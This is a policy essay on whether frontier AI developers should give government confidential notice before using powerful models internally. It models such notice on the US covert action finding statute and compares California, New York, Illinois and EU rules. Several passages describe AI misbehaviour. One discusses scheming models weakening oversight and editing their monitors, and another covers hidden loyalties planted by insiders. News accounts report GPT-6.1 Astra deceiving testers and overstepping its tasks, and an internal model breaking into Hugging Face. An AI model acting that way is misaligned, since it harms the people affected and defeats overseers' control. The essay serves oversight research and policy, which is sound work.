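# Should AI developers have to notify government before using powerful models internally? The covert action finding as a model

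## What is internal deployment, and why compare it to covert action?

Internal deployment means making an AI model available for use only within the company that developed it. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff usually work with a new model for weeks or months before customers can, and some models never go on sale. While a model is available only internally, outsiders may know little about what it can do or how the company is using it.

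Most regulation of frontier AI still centres on release. Governments could also require companies to notify them before using a powerful model internally. A senior person at the company would sign a confidential statement and send it to a regulator, or to a small group of officials with security clearance. United States law already has a similar requirement for covert action, in which the government acts in secret to influence events in another country. Before it does so, the President must sign a document called a finding, and certain members of Congress must receive it. Whether a similar requirement would suit AI developers depends first on what internal deployment is and what could go wrong during it.

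### Where internal deployment begins and ends

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively inside the developer's organisation. Training, the computation that produces the model, comes earlier, as does most testing of what the model can do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) places the start of internal deployment at the point where a system moves from development into operation, performing tasks and producing value for its developer. Release, or external deployment, opens the model to customers or the public.

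Developers make much the same distinctions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different precautions at each stage. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). At internal deployment, it tests alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitors behaviour closely. A company that changes its safeguards at the start of internal deployment has to know when that stage starts, so a legal duty could be tied to a point the company already identifies.

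Internal deployment can be hard to distinguish from testing. As Stix and colleagues point out, developers may discover what a system can do by giving it to early users on their own staff, a practice software companies call dogfooding. An engineer who tries a new model on a real fault in the company's code is both testing and using it. The distinction matters because the EU AI Act arguably covers internal deployment but not the research and testing that precede it, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Pistillo also cites a definition under which a model remains internal even when the company lets a few outside experts use it.

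### What the models do there

Writing software is the most familiar use. Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024, and by January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put his company's figure at about 90 percent. Much of that code helps build the company's next model. Developers also use AI to prepare training data, write training programs and analyse experiments. Amodei has said that Claude, Anthropic's model, plays a very active role in designing its successor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028.

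Other uses have less to do with research. Pistillo mentions use in legal and personnel departments and in security reviews, where a model looks for weaknesses in the company's own systems. Kwon and Casper add analysing private data about users' behaviour.

For these jobs, a company may give the model more freedom than it would have with any customer. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with every request, because refusals get in the way of research. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change its experimental code and start training runs on its servers. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite the model's standing instructions. The model staff use can therefore carry quite different risks from the one customers later buy, even when both come from the same training run.

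One can reasonably argue that internal deployment concerns only the company. It controls the environment, can identify, discipline and dismiss the employees who use the model, and would be the first to suffer if its own tools failed. Stix and colleagues answer that a company faces less commercial pressure to make a model safe when the model is used only internally, because no customers can complain and its reputation does not depend on the result. They concede that their account of internal systems is partly speculative, because companies publish so little about them. The stronger reply seems to be that some of the possible harms would fall on people outside the company, who have no say in how much risk it accepts.

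### How long the gap can be

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to the model's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a model. OpenAI completed Voice Engine, a system for imitating voices, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. Stix and colleagues also cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared.

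A more recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, states that the model was available internally for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. The difference between six months and six weeks doesn't show that the gap is shrinking, because the second figure is a minimum, it runs to an announcement instead of a release, and there are only two cases. In both cases, outsiders learned the length of the gap only after it had ended.

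The gap can also be permanent, and Stix and colleagues give two reasons a developer might prefer that. First, a model that can do the work of AI researchers could be worth more as labour than as a product, since a company with a few hundred researchers might gain the equivalent of tens of millions. Second, if a company expects whoever reaches human-level AI first to take most of the market, it has little reason to show its rivals what it has. Safe Superintelligence has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. If it keeps to that plan, every model it builds before then may stay in-house.

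On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a prominent model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that observers had expected its main advance to be in handling tasks without human assistance.

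A rule that required notice at release would never have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra. It is harder to say whether a rule about internal use would have. Ray and Gangwar describe problems that OpenAI found in testing, but neither reports that staff had used the model for their work. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships a product, which would be true whether or not staff had used it. The case therefore shows that a capable and troublesome model can exist without being released, but not that anyone was relying on it.

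The record is clearer for the model that followed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, from the GPT-6.2 models' system card, that OpenAI had been using them internally under controls similar to those for outside users. The card also describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model OpenAI is deploying externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, a level on the company's own scale of how far a model could help to build better AI. The word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on internal use. But a system card normally comes out with the product, after internal use has been going on for a while, and a model that the company shelves may never get one.

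### Two threats, and the insider

Stix and colleagues focus on two ways in which internal deployment could harm people outside the company. In one, the company loses control of the system. They call an AI "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company unknowingly used such a system for AI research, the system would have computing power, access to the code and a role in training later models. It might write code faster than engineers could review it, and it might have permission to change the tools meant to monitor it. It could then gather resources, or weaken the oversight of its successors, while appearing to do its work well.

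The findings on GPT-6.1 Astra show that deception and overstepping can occur in a leading company's newest model, which makes the scenario less remote than it was when Stix and colleagues wrote. But this behaviour was far from a sustained hidden plan, and in this case OpenAI's tests caught it before release.

The other threat could arise even if the AI obeys its developers. If AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI speeds it up again, a company could pull far ahead of everyone else in what Stix and colleagues call an internal intelligence explosion. The few people in charge of the company might acquire economic and political power without any government noticing, let alone checking it. Stix and colleagues suggest that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. This threat is the more speculative of the two because it depends on how fast the feedback loop would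 run and how easily a company could turn technical capability into power over other people.

The danger may also come from one person who has exclusive access but no authority to use it as they please. Stix and colleagues mention a rogue employee who uses an internal system for private ends or tampers with the training of the next one. In the worst version, the employee plants a hidden loyalty that passes from each generation of models to the next, so the company keeps building systems that serve somebody else.

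An internal-use notice would need to address these dangers differently. If the danger is the system itself, the company's leaders are among the potential victims, so they would have good reason to report honestly, though they might not know what to report. An executive who meant to use the model to gain power would know what to leave out, and might be the person the law required to sign the notice. Information about who has access and how the company watches them would help a regulator assess the risk from rogue employees, but it would also help a thief. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore recommend that companies submit such details mainly to regulators in confidence and keep them out of public summaries.

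### The finding as a model

Covert action is US government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden. Under 50 U.S.C. 3093, the President must determine in a written finding that the action is necessary. The finding ordinarily goes to the House and Senate intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances the President may restrict it to the Gang of Eight, meaning the party leaders of both houses and the senior member from each party on the two committees. The President does not need the consent of the members who receive the finding.

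Writers on internal deployment have looked to other fields for models. Stix and colleagues draw mainly on the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and to drug companies, which must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. Nuclear and drug companies generally need permission to proceed, and the public usually knows that the reactor or drug exists. The law on findings covers activities whose existence may be secret, and it requires notice but not permission. The comparison with covert action is narrow and rests on that statute.

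Internal deployment resembles covert action in three ways. Both have real reasons for secrecy. Exposing a covert action can endanger agents and wreck the operation, and a developer that describes its best model may inform competitors or attract people who want to steal it. In both, a handful of people make the decision, and someone outside that group could be told without informing the public. Stix and colleagues come close to this last point when they recommend that companies share information about a model's capabilities and safeguards with cleared staff and relevant government agencies before internal deployment. A finding would add the signature of one identifiable person, who takes responsibility in advance for a decision that might otherwise have no clear owner.

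A company differs greatly from an intelligence agency. The Central Intelligence Agency acts on the President's authority and needs a finding before it may begin a covert action, whereas a private firm needs no general authorisation to use its own software. Congress can stop an intelligence operation by refusing to fund it, but it cannot stop a company's project this way because the company spends its own money. A President who signs a finding can be impeached or voted out of office, while a company's chief executive is unelected and answers to a board and investors, who may be content to keep the project secret.

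The two signers also differ in what they know. A President approving a covert action can describe the plan, even if it later goes badly. A developer may have to use its model to learn what it can do, and Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems keep changing as staff retrain them and connect them to other tools. A notice that was honest and complete when signed could fail to describe the system in use a few weeks later.

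## What does US law require before a covert action?

Section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, covers a covert action from the President's decision onwards. Most of it concerns what the President must put in writing, who must receive it and by when. It also includes rules for covert actions that change after approval, as AI systems can.

Congress assembled these rules over four decades, often after learning of an operation too late to influence it. In 1974, after revelations about secret military operations in Southeast Asia, it passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* explains that the amendment barred the CIA from spending appropriated money on a covert action unless the President found it important to national security and reported it to the appropriate committees, initially six. The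 Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the recipients to the two new intelligence committees, set up procedures for advance notice and created the Gang of Eight option. (*Covert Action* dates the repeal of Hughes-Ryan to 1980, while Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* dates it to 1991.) Congress rewrote the law after the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels. President George H. W. Bush vetoed one version in November 1990 and signed another in August 1991. The 1991 law was the first statute to define covert action, and it required written findings and prohibited retroactive ones. Congress tightened the reporting rules in 2010 and added a duty to plan for leaks in 2014. The table of contents of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which includes that year's intelligence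 law, shows no change to the rules on findings.

### Which operations need a finding

The definition of covert action covers any hidden government attempt to influence conditions abroad, however small. On a plain reading, secretly paying for a series of newspaper articles in a foreign capital requires a finding, just as arming a rebel force does.

The statute's definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, as well as traditional counterintelligence. It also excludes traditional diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities, routine support for those activities, and routine support for other agencies' overt work abroad.

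The military exclusion has been the hardest to apply. The members of Congress who settled the final text in 1991 meant it to cover operations under a US military commander, connected with hostilities that were under way or that the government had approved or begun planning for, where the US role in the overall operation would be public. People can still dispute whether it covers secret preparations made far in advance. In its report on the 2010 intelligence bill, the House Intelligence Committee complained that the Defense Department was labelling secret intelligence gathering "Operational Preparation of the Environment" on "the slightest nexus" to some distant, theoretical operation, and warned that such work often escaped the committee's scrutiny. Defense officials maintained that their activities were passive information gathering, whereas covert action tries to change how a foreign target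 behaves.

Under Section 3093, nobody outside the executive branch is responsible for settling disagreements about whether the reporting rules apply to an operation, so the people running it have a large say. An AI company could similarly influence whether a notice law applies by describing its engineers' early use of a model as testing.

A hypothetical operation shows how the rules work when everyone agrees that a plan is a covert action. In February 2027, the CIA proposes to pay secretly for transmitters and training for an independent radio network in a country where the government is censoring the press before an election. A private foundation in a neighbouring country will pass on the money, and the State Department will lend two officers to manage the training. The CIA aims to influence political conditions abroad and wants to hide the source of the funds. None of the exclusions seems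 to apply, so the plan goes to the President.

### What the President signs

The President must determine that the operation is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and is important to national security. Covert support for a free radio network, for example, would have to serve a policy such as supporting a fair election in that country. A belief that the network would be a good thing would not be enough. But the statute does not expressly require the President to cite evidence for the determination or to explain why open support would fail.

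On Monday, March 1, the President makes the determination and signs a written finding. The statute allows the finding to be written after the decision only if the government has to act immediately and there is no time to prepare one. The President must still make the decision before the operation begins, and someone must make a written record of it at the time. The written finding must follow as soon as possible, within 48 hours of the decision at most. If police were about to raid the network's studio and the President approved an operation at 9 p.m. on Monday, the finding would be due by 9 p.m. on Wednesday, March 3.

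The finding must name every department or agency that will fund the operation or take a significant part in it, so this one names the CIA and the State Department. The two officers on loan must follow either the CIA's rules or written rules that their own department has adopted for such work. The finding must also disclose whether the government expects to use a third party outside its control, as it does here with the foundation. The text requires the President to specify only whether there will be such a party, so the finding could apparently leave out the foundation's name.

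More surprisingly, the statute also does not require a finding to include a cost estimate, a risk assessment or an end date. A short finding could meet every condition in the statute and support an operation for years.

If a CIA officer, expecting approval, had paid a deposit on a studio on February 22, the March 1 finding could not have covered the payment. Apart from the 48-hour emergency exception, a finding may not authorise any aspect of a covert action "which already has occurred". President Reagan had prohibited retroactive findings by directive in 1987, but a later President could have revoked that directive without asking Congress. The 1991 law made the prohibition statutory, so a President can no longer revoke it alone.

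A finding also cannot authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a US statute. The text does not mention foreign law, and secret payments to a radio network might well be illegal in the network's country. A separate clause forbids any covert action intended to influence politics, public opinion, policies or the media in the United States. The President could not lawfully approve the plan if the CIA hoped that American newspapers would repeat the network's stories and sway a vote in Congress.

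For each type of activity within a covert action, the President must also establish a written plan for responding if that activity becomes public without authorisation.

### Who receives the report, and when

The report to the intelligence committees must be in writing and must ordinarily reach them as soon as possible after the President approves the finding and before the operation starts. The CIA plans to ship the first transmitters on March 8, which leaves a week, but the statute sets no minimum interval between the report and the start. A President who waited until the morning of March 8 would have trouble showing that this was "as soon as possible", but the report would still have arrived before the operation began, and members would have had little chance to study the plan.

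The chair of each committee must also receive a copy of the finding signed by the President. This applies no matter how many members of Congress the President informs, or how late, so at least two of them should eventually have a copy.

Beyond the report, agencies involved in a covert action must keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures, and must hand over material the committees request, including the legal basis for the action. These duties are subject to "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. When Bush signed the 1991 law, he wrote in his *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991) that its disclosure provisions could not reduce the President's constitutional authority to withhold information whose disclosure might significantly harm foreign relations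 or national security.

The President may report a finding only to the Gang of Eight, plus any other congressional leaders the President chooses to include, after determining that this limit is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The option grew out of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, which President Carter did not disclose to the intelligence committees in advance because he feared a leak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future Presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress said in 1980 that it had "rare" cases in mind. The 1991 negotiators wrote in their report, but not in the statute, that the option was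 for operations so sensitive or so risky to life that as few people as possible should know.

In the radio case, the President believes that a leak could get the network's staff killed, and on March 3 reports the finding only to the eight, with a written statement of the reasons for restricting access. The President must tell the other committee members that a finding has gone only to the eight, and give them a general description of it. The President must also record which members received the finding and on what date, which could matter if someone later denied having known.

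Within 180 days of the statement of reasons, by August 30, 2027, the President must either open the finding to every member of both committees or submit a new statement explaining why access must stay limited. A new statement on August 30 would start another 180-day period, ending on February 26, 2028, and the statute doesn't limit the number of renewals. The Research Service describes the new statement as going to all committee members, but the statute sends it only to those who already have access, so only they can judge the President's reasons.

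The statute also covers cases where the President tells nobody in Congress beforehand. If the CIA shipped the transmitters on March 2 and the White House hadn't told the committees or the eight, the President would have to "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and state the reasons for not giving prior notice. The law doesn't define "timely", and Congress and the White House have disagreed about whether it means a few days or as long as the President thinks necessary.

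This late report must go to the full committees, so, as the Research Service points out, a President who skips prior notice appears to lose the option of limiting it to eight people. That gives a President who cares about secrecy a modest reason to report on time. The statute applies the "timely fashion" duty only where the President has given neither form of advance notice, although a later summary, the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), applies it to Gang of Eight reports as well.

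### When the plan changes

By June 2027, the radio network's staff are receiving threats, and the CIA wants to give their guards weapons. The President must ensure that Congress receives written notice of any significant change to an approved covert action or significant undertaking under an existing finding. This notice follows the same rules as the original finding. If the CIA plans to deliver the weapons on June 14, notice should ordinarily arrive before then, and it goes to the eight members of Congress if they are still the only ones with access.

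To decide whether an undertaking is significant, the President must consider whether it:

- involves a significant risk of loss of life;
- requires an expansion of existing authorities, including those for research, development or operations;
- uses significant funds or other resources;
- requires notice under the separate rules on intelligence funding;
- creates a significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods; or
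- could foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic relations if it became public.

Weapons for the guards would clearly raise the question of loss of life, and they might go beyond what the President had authorised. A spare transmitter probably would not count as a significant change. The statute leaves cases between these two to the President's judgement, because it lists factors to consider and sets no threshold. Every covert action needs a finding, however small the action, but only a significant change needs a fresh notice. An operation could therefore grow in small steps until it was far from the original description, without any single step that plainly required a report. The committees should still learn of some of these changes through the general duty to keep them currently informed.

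Internal AI models would raise the same difficulty. Some of the factors, such as new permissions or a large increase in resources, would carry over fairly easily, but damage to diplomatic relations would need a substitute.

### Notice without consent

The President does not need Congress's consent. Congress stated in the 1980 law that nothing in it should be read as requiring the committees' approval before an intelligence activity starts, a provision Senator Howard Baker had pushed for. If all eight members objected to the radio network on March 4, the CIA could still ship the transmitters on March 8. The members could take their objections to the President and, over time, try to persuade their colleagues to withhold money. Some observers quoted by the Research Service think an administration would hesitate to go ahead against their wishes, but that constraint is political rather than legal.

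Congress probably could not constitutionally give its committees a veto over covert actions. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing legislation, and President Bush cited the case against some other provisions of the 1991 Act. Because the ruling concerns the division of power between Congress and the President, it would not stop Congress from letting a regulator approve or refuse a private company's plans. Congress could therefore choose whether AI developers must obtain permission or only give notice, a choice it probably does not have when its own committees review covert actions.

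The duty to make a written finding has firmer legal backing than the duty to report it to Congress. Section 3093 contains no penalty for breaking its rules, but Section 3094 bars spending on a covert action until the President has issued a finding. A President who signed a finding and then told nobody would violate the reporting rules without triggering that ban.

A law on internal AI use would need some version of each part below, including those the covert action statute handles weakly.

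| Part | Rule for covert action | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any US government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role | Excludes intelligence gathering and traditional military, diplomatic and law enforcement work; no outside body decides disputed cases |
| Author | The President, who makes the determination and signs the finding | In an emergency, a written record of the decision can come first |
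| Content | Necessity for an identifiable foreign policy objective; importance to national security; agencies involved; whether third parties will take part | No required cost estimate, risk assessment or end date; cannot authorise past acts or breaches of US law |
| Timing | Finding before the action; report as soon as possible after approval and before the action starts | 48 hours to complete an emergency finding; if no prior notice, a report "in a timely fashion" with reasons |
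| Recipient | Both intelligence committees, with a signed copy for each chair | Gang of Eight only in extraordinary circumstances, with written reasons and a review every 180 days; no recipient has a veto |
| Update | Written notice of significant changes and undertakings, under the same rules as the finding | The President judges what is significant |
| Sanction | None in section 3093; section 3094 bars spending without a finding | The spending ban does not depend on whether the President has reported to Congress |

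## What must developers already tell governments about models they use internally?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report to the state on the risks of internal use. New York and Illinois will do the same from January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act may cover some internal models, but its wording does not make clear which ones. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements tied to public release. None of these rules clearly requires a company to tell a government before it starts using a particular model internally.

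### California's two documents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its duties on internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence, could therefore be exempt from these duties however capable its models became.

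SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need a report. SB 53 addresses internal use through two other documents.

One is the frontier AI framework, which the company publishes on its website to describe how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets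 around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads this as a duty to explain, before extensive internal use, why the company believes its safeguards are adequate. The statute's wording seems looser. A framework has to describe the company's general approach to such reviews, and one framework can cover every model the company builds. The company must follow its framework, but it doesn't have to publish anything when it conducts a particular review.

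The other document is a summary that a large developer must send to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months. It covers any assessments the developer has made of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff from the evaluation group METR, describes the alternative schedule as "arranged with" the office, but under the California law the developer does not need the office's agreement.

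SB 53 keeps these summaries confidential by exempting them from the state's public records law and requiring Cal OES to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the secure portal where companies submit them, which is run through the state's cybersecurity centre. The law allows the office to pass reports of safety incidents to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. It has no matching clause for the internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether anyone outside Cal OES would see them.

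According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments of their internal models, but legislators amended it to require confidential summaries instead. The result is something like the compromise behind the covert action finding.

### Why a summary is not a notice

If a developer gives a new model to its research staff on January 5, 2027, and its next summary is due on March 31, Cal OES could wait 85 days to learn anything about the model. Claude Mythos Preview's six weeks or more of internal use could easily fall between two quarterly filings. GPT-4's six months of internal use would have spanned at least one deadline, but the summary could still have arrived months after that use began.

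Even then, the summary might not show that staff were using a new model. SB 53 doesn't list what a summary must contain, so a company could apparently leave out the model's name, when staff began using it, what they use it for and which company systems it can change. It could also assess several models together and describe the result in a paragraph.

The duty also applies only if there is an assessment to summarise. A company can't put off assessments indefinitely, because its framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, and it must follow that framework. But the company writes the framework, so it could commit to an assessment twice a year instead of one before each new model goes into use.

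SB 53 doesn't require any particular person to sign the summary, whereas a finding ties the decision to the President. Cal OES "shall review" developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to review internal-use summaries. A company that lied in one would still break the law, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

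The summary is better than a finding in one respect, because it gives Cal OES at least a condensed judgement of risk, while a finding need not include a risk assessment. Cal OES may still not learn when or how the company started using the model. But a notice copied closely from the finding would lose the judgement of risk that Cal OES already gets.

Incident reports could also reveal internal use, since the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved it. But the California Legislature defined these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows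 materially increased catastrophic risk. This category excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to provoke it, so the deception OpenAI found when testing GPT-6.1 Astra may not have qualified.

A case from July 2026 shows how much could fall outside the definition. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) recounts that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Under SB 53, a break-in that injured nobody would be reportable only if it caused damage on a catastrophic scale or the model had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

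### How California is carrying out the law

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published about a year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as an attempt to generate evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. Important choices remain open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

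For internal use, SB 53's provisions for checking reports are weaker than its reporting requirements. The law gives Cal OES no express power to inspect an internal model or demand the full assessment behind a summary, and an official who has only the summary can't tell whether it is accurate and fair. Whistleblowers could help, because the law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state's attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger.

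Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law needs to develop. They want California to build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which is largely a problem of internal use. One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES, so some of its ideas may reach the people running the system.

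Beginning on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers. Neither public document has to describe the internal-use summaries, so the public may not even learn how many companies have filed one.

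SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A company using a model for secret government work might therefore have to tell California less about it.

### New York and Illinois add a register

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and requires a framework and summaries of internal-use assessments similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

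Developers will send the summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The law is plainly meant to keep the summaries out of public view, but its exemption from the state's freedom of information rules refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, while the duty to file them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, and the law separately requires a confidential way to submit the summaries.

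New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The company must therefore file in advance, even for a model it doesn't release. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the company renews it every two years or when the information materially changes. The law doesn't require a list of models, so a company with a current statement could start using new models without adding them to it.

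New York's law lets the office ask for more. The statement must contain all the information the office requires, and the office may adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Arguably, these powers allow New York to require a notice for each model without a new statute. A developer would probably answer that a form identifying companies and a general power to make rules can't support a substantial new duty. The law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover a model used only by staff in San Francisco.

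The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the same pattern. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027. From that date, a large developer must have a disclosure statement and renew it every year. It must also send summaries of internal-use assessments to the state's emergency management agency, apparently from the same date, because the clause on summaries gives no later one. Officials may see the summaries only if they need to, and the state's Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to the summaries. The duty to publish a framework starts on January 1, 2028.

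Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit, also from 2028. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The audit covers the whole section of the law that requires the internal-use summaries, and the auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, so an auditor could compare a summary with the assessment behind it. The developer then publishes the auditor's report with sensitive parts removed and sends that version to the state. Because the audit is annual, it might not uncover a missing summary until many months after it was due.

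### Does the EU AI Act reach a model that stays inside?

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained network, while a system also includes the software and tools through which people use the model. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them "into service". For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the same article mentions only placing them on the market.

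This difference in wording matters for internal use. Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that gives engineers in its Paris office an internal coding assistant has arguably put a system into service, even if its headquarters are in California. It is less clear whether the company has also placed the underlying model on the market, and the Act's special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models apply to the model rather than the system.

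Pistillo argues that a model used internally has usually been "placed on the market" under the EU AI Act. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with a model until the company connects it to tools and gives it permissions, so most internal models would become part of a system. Pistillo also suggests other ways the Act could apply. A developer might place a system on the market by making it available for its own business in the EU, it might count as a user of the system through its staff in the EU, or its EU staff might use the output of a system running abroad.

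The argument has weak points. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties by themselves. Recital 97 also says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to serving outside customers and don't affect people's rights. But it says models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models, should always be subject to the relevant duties. That supports covering frontier models, but it doesn't settle whether the Act applies at all to a model that never reaches a customer.

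A further difficulty is that the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model it uses for AI research. To answer that, a regulator would need to argue that, under Recital 97, the model is already on the market because staff are using it.

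Article 2(8) raises a similar problem. It excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Developers could argue that everything they do before release is research. Pistillo replies that the exclusion ends when a company puts the system into service internally, because the Act treats a provider's own use as a form of putting into service. This seems the more natural reading for systems, since otherwise the words "own use" would have little effect for an AI company. But Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises Pistillo's memorandum, concedes that exactly which activities are excluded still needs to be defined.

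Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Apollo Research gives the example of a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. A model that helps build the company's next commercial product would not be excluded, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

Andrš, writing in *Lawfare* after the Hugging Face break-in, warns that companies can't assume a model falls outside the Act just because it stays in-house. Apollo Research also thinks the Act can apply to internal models, but calls the question open. The argument that the Act covers internal systems used in the EU is stronger than the argument that it covers the models inside them.

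If the Act does cover an internal general-purpose model, Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission could receive this notification before any employee uses the model, but the notification concerns the model's scale, and the developer wouldn't have to say when internal use will begin.

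### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out steps developers can take to comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance in another way. The Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

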